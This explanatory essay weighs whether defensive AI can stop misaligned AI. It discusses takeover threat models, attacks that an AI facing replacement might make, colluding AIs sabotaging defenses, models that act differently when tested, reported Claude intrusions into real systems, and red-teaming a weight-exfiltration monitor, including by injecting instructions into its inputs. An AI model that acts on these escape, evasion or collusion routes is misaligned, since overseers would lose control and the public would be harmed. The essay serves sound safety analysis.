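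In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad portfolio of defenses. Alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, is only one part. They consider the most neglected part to be resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain resilience at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of DNA orders. These measures would help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They argue that restricting AI models relies on a single chokepoint that one technical breakthrough could remove.

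Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip that process. A hospital can't, so the slow adoption that may protect workers' jobs also delays its defenses. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies and organizations to act together, which the US government has not been good at arranging.

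### Why a good AI might still lose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that in many scenarios even powerful, good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience would solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that people could not correct or switch off, or building a massive defense system.

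Byrnes's argument depends heavily on attack being easier than defense. It might be if, as O'Keefe suspects, an AI needs no defense against its own weapons. As a crude example, he imagined an AI making the atmosphere unbreathable. Data centers don't need breathable air, but people would have to live in sealed buildings, and most would probably die.

O'Keefe adds the important condition that the AI no longer needs human labor for its upkeep. In 2026 it still does, because people replace failed chips, run the power plants and make the spare parts. An AI that killed them would soon shut down. That protection will weaken as robots take over such work. Researchers could track it by estimating how long a data center and its power supply would keep running without people.

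Much of the disagreement between Buterin and Byrnes is about whether defenders will have better AI in time, be free to use it, get a second chance if they fail, and be able to trust it.

### Lead time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for making the most of "adaptation buffers," periods in which defenders can prepare. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines a buffer as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, similarly describes a limited "defender's window" for hacking.

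The value of a buffer depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose the unprotected share of computers halves every *H* months, and attackers get the new capability after *L* months. The share still exposed when they get it is

2^(−*L*/*H*)

| Time for the unprotected share to halve | Exposed after a 3-month lead | Exposed after a 6-month lead | Exposed after a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
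| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

One way to estimate *L* is to compare closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it without any company monitoring them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general ability on December 3, 2026, and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. The gap is larger for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (summarized in October in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

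One clue to *H* is that at least 61% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May 2026 still had no known fix more than 160 days later. At that pace, the unfixed share takes over seven months to halve. A lead of six and a half months would leave about 54% of the flaws unfixed, before counting the time users take to install the fixes. To cut the exposed share to 1% in that time, defenders would have to halve it every month.

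The formula is too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that the exposed share keeps halving, but some old devices never get updates. If these make up 10% of all devices, a six-month lead with a two-month halving time leaves 21% exposed instead of 12.5%. The formula also assumes that every defender starts on the first day. When a company gives a new model to a few large organizations first, a school that gets access three months later has lost half of a six-month lead.

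Closed models' lead over open ones may also shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such trends often don't continue, but a defense plan that needs a permanent six-month lead is risky.

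The leading AI companies' head start helps defenders against a hacker with a downloaded model, but it may favor the attacker when the threat is a misaligned AI. Such an AI is most likely to appear inside one of those companies, as its newest and most capable model, and everyone else would then be defending with older models. A reader of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* wrote that it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not for the world's most powerful ones. Buterin partly agrees. He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants several to keep up with one another.

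### What a defender may do

The company that runs a defensive AI is responsible for what the AI does, and usually has to keep it within the law. The company can let its AI search its own network and disconnect an infected machine, but it generally can't let the AI break into a stranger's server to delete a hostile program. It needs the owner's permission for that, or help from the police, who may have no authority if the server is abroad. An attacking AI doesn't have to follow these rules, so it could copy itself onto any computer it can break into and hire people with stolen money.

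Suppose the number of computers running a hostile AI doubles every day, and a court takes ten days to approve an order against it. The AI could spread from one computer to about a thousand while the defenders wait. Defenders also have advantages, including legal funding, public credibility and cooperation from the companies that rent out computing power. If those companies can recognize the hostile program and shut it down the same day, the court's delay matters much less.

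LeCun's comparison with the police is helpful because police have powers that private citizens lack. Governments could give a defensive AI similar powers, but then a mistake or hidden flaw in that AI would do more damage. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) also recommends good AI as the practical remedy for bad AI, but combines it with backup systems, recovery standards and a "kill-switch" that people control. The switch is a sensible precaution, but an attacker who seized it could turn off the defense.

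Human control also takes time. The PaperCut attacker's agents gained full control of one network in five minutes, so a defensive AI that waited fifteen minutes for approval would have acted too late. A reasonable compromise is to let the defensive AI take reversible steps immediately and ask a person before anything else. It could disconnect a hospital computer on its own, because someone can reconnect it if that was a mistake, but it would need approval to attack a foreign power station, because nobody could undo the consequences.

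The experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think people can largely control AI agents with well-established security measures and policy choices. That is plausible for agents on a company's own network, where the company decides what they may access, but Byrnes was worried about AGIs that nobody controls.

### Whether one failure is recoverable

Layered defenses work only if every route to disaster has enough layers. Suppose a hostile AI could seize power by any of five routes, and each route has two independent layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that at least one route works is about 5%. Now add a sixth route with a single layer that fails 30% of the time. That chance rises to about 33%, and extra protection on the first five routes cannot bring it below 30%.

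Buterin has a good reply, which is that defenses don't have to be perfect to discourage an attack. Suppose an AI already gets 60% of what it wants peacefully, and an attack would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%. Even patchy defenses might keep it below that.

But an AI that expects its developers to replace it in a few months may have much less to lose. If waiting would bring it only 2%, an attack with a 3% chance of success makes sense. Buterin's deterrent therefore works best on an AI that is already secure and powerful, which is the case he had in mind. A desperate AI is more likely to attack early, but its attacks would usually fail, and a failed attack would warn people while they could still respond.

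### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

Several of Buterin's critics pointed out that people in the *AI 2027* scenario would get their defenses from AI, and that the best AIs are working together. The AIs could withhold a filter or vaccine that interfered with their plans, or deliver one that didn't work. More powerful AI wouldn't solve this. People would need some of their AI systems to be trustworthy, or at least unwilling to cooperate with the others, and would have to test the products themselves.

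Evidence from 2026 shows more ordinary ways AI can fail its owners. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it examined.

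The models weren't trying to seize power, so these incidents are weak evidence for the worst fears about AI. They are stronger evidence about defensive AI, which also has to break into test systems, study attacks and judge which machines it may touch. If a defensive system misjudges where it is, it can break into machines it has no permission to access.

Tests may not reveal such problems in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Claude did the reverse when it mistook real systems for part of a test. Both problems make good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that serious risks from AI acting on its own may be close. He wants qualified outsiders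 to test the most powerful models for dangers including loss of control, and governments to be able to block a release. Such tests would be worth having, but regulators would have to check that the models weren't behaving well only because they were being tested.

An attacker can also turn a company's own AI against it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's investigation found that they had hijacked an AI tool. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (*The Jerusalem Post*, November 2026) reports a security executive's view that only the tool was new. The other steps, such as sham job interviews, needed no AI. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cautions that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts, which makes them a poor guide to how much harm AI is adding.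 Still, anyone who gives a defensive AI access to valuable systems has to protect that AI as well.

Adding more AI defenders doesn't necessarily help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why groups of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

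Adding AI guards could fail to improve defense if each one checks less because it relies on the others. Suppose one careful guard catches 80% of dangerous actions. Three equally careful guards working independently would catch 99.2%. But if each checks only half as often, each catches 40%, and together they catch 78%, slightly less than one careful guard. Three copies of the same model would probably do worse still, because they would tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

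### "Defensive AI will handle misaligned AI"

People often compress the optimistic case into a sentence like this one. Its parts have very different amounts of support.

| Part of the sentence | What it leaves open | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Defensive AI" | Which system, who runs it, and what it may do without asking | AI finds and fixes software flaws well, but has also entered real systems by mistake |
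| "will" | By when, and with what probability | Closed models lead open ones in hacking by six to seven months, and many defenders are slower than that |
| "handle" | Whether it detects an attack, stops it or repairs the damage, and how often | Firewalls and ordinary hardening stopped or limited some AI-run attacks |
| "misaligned AI" | Whether it is weaker or stronger than the defender | Almost none for an AI stronger than every defender |

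It is plausible that a well-run AI guard will usually stop a weaker or equal AI on machines the guard's owner controls. But nobody has described the steps by which good AI would stop the most capable AI in the world after its makers lose control of it, let alone tested them. Kokotajlo asked Buterin for something like those steps, suggesting a page on protective technologies that people could start building now and another on where Buterin's story would depart from *AI 2027*.

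A mechanism-level case would start from a much narrower claim. For example, a company might claim that through 2027, its monitoring system will stop its AI coding agents from copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) to an outside computer. The attacker in this example is the company's newest model. The monitor checks each agent's actions, cuts the connection when it detects a suspicious transfer, and alerts a person.

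To test the claim, the company could hire skilled outsiders who know exactly how the monitor works and have them direct the agents' attempts to get past it. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%. The outsiders would have to repeat the test with each new model. They should also attack the monitor itself by hiding instructions in the files it reads, and check whether it conceals misconduct by an agent built on the same model.

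The company would also need to publish what the monitor costs to run and how many of the company's agents it covers, since an agent that a hurried engineer starts outside the monitored system would go unmonitored. False alarms also take time to review. If the agents perform a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, people must review 1,000 alarms daily. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people, and tired reviewers may start to approve everything.

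Finally, the company would need to plan for misses. A monitor that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts. Drills could show whether the company and its partners can find and shut down every copy of a harmless escaped program, and how many hours that takes. Good results on all of this would give the company a strong case about one kind of misaligned AI in one place. Another company would need its own tests, and so would anyone claiming that the monitor works on a much more capable model.

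### "A misaligned AI needs to win only once, so humanity will lose"

This pessimistic sentence has similar gaps, since it assumes that someone will build an AI that is both able to take power and disposed to do so. LeCun denies the second part. The reckless agents of 2026 show that developers can't yet reliably keep their models within limits, but they don't prove him wrong, because they were pursuing tasks that people had given them.

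The claim that an attacker needs to win only once holds only for victories that nobody can reverse. Breaking into hundreds of servers is reversible, because their owners can rebuild them. A pessimist has to name a step that would give an AI lasting control and explain how the AI would achieve it. If the step is releasing a pathogen, the pessimist has to explain who or what would make it in a laboratory and how the AI would keep its own power plants running afterward.

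It also doesn't follow that humanity will lose. If each attempt by an AI has a 5% chance of success and people shut the AI down after the first failure, the total risk is 5%. If the AI can make 20 attempts without anyone noticing, the risk is 64%. The pessimist's conclusion therefore depends on how often failed attempts go undetected, which the slogan leaves out.

Researchers could safely measure parts of how well operators can remove an escaped AI agent. In a sealed copy of the internet, they could give an agent a goal that requires money and computers, let operators try to remove it, and record how long it survives and how often the operators catch it. If the operators also had the latest AI and the best agents still went from lasting an hour one year to a month the next, the pessimists' case would be much stronger. If operators kept removing every copy within hours as the agents improved,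 pessimists would have to explain why a real escape would go differently. They might point out that an agent could recognize the test and hold back.
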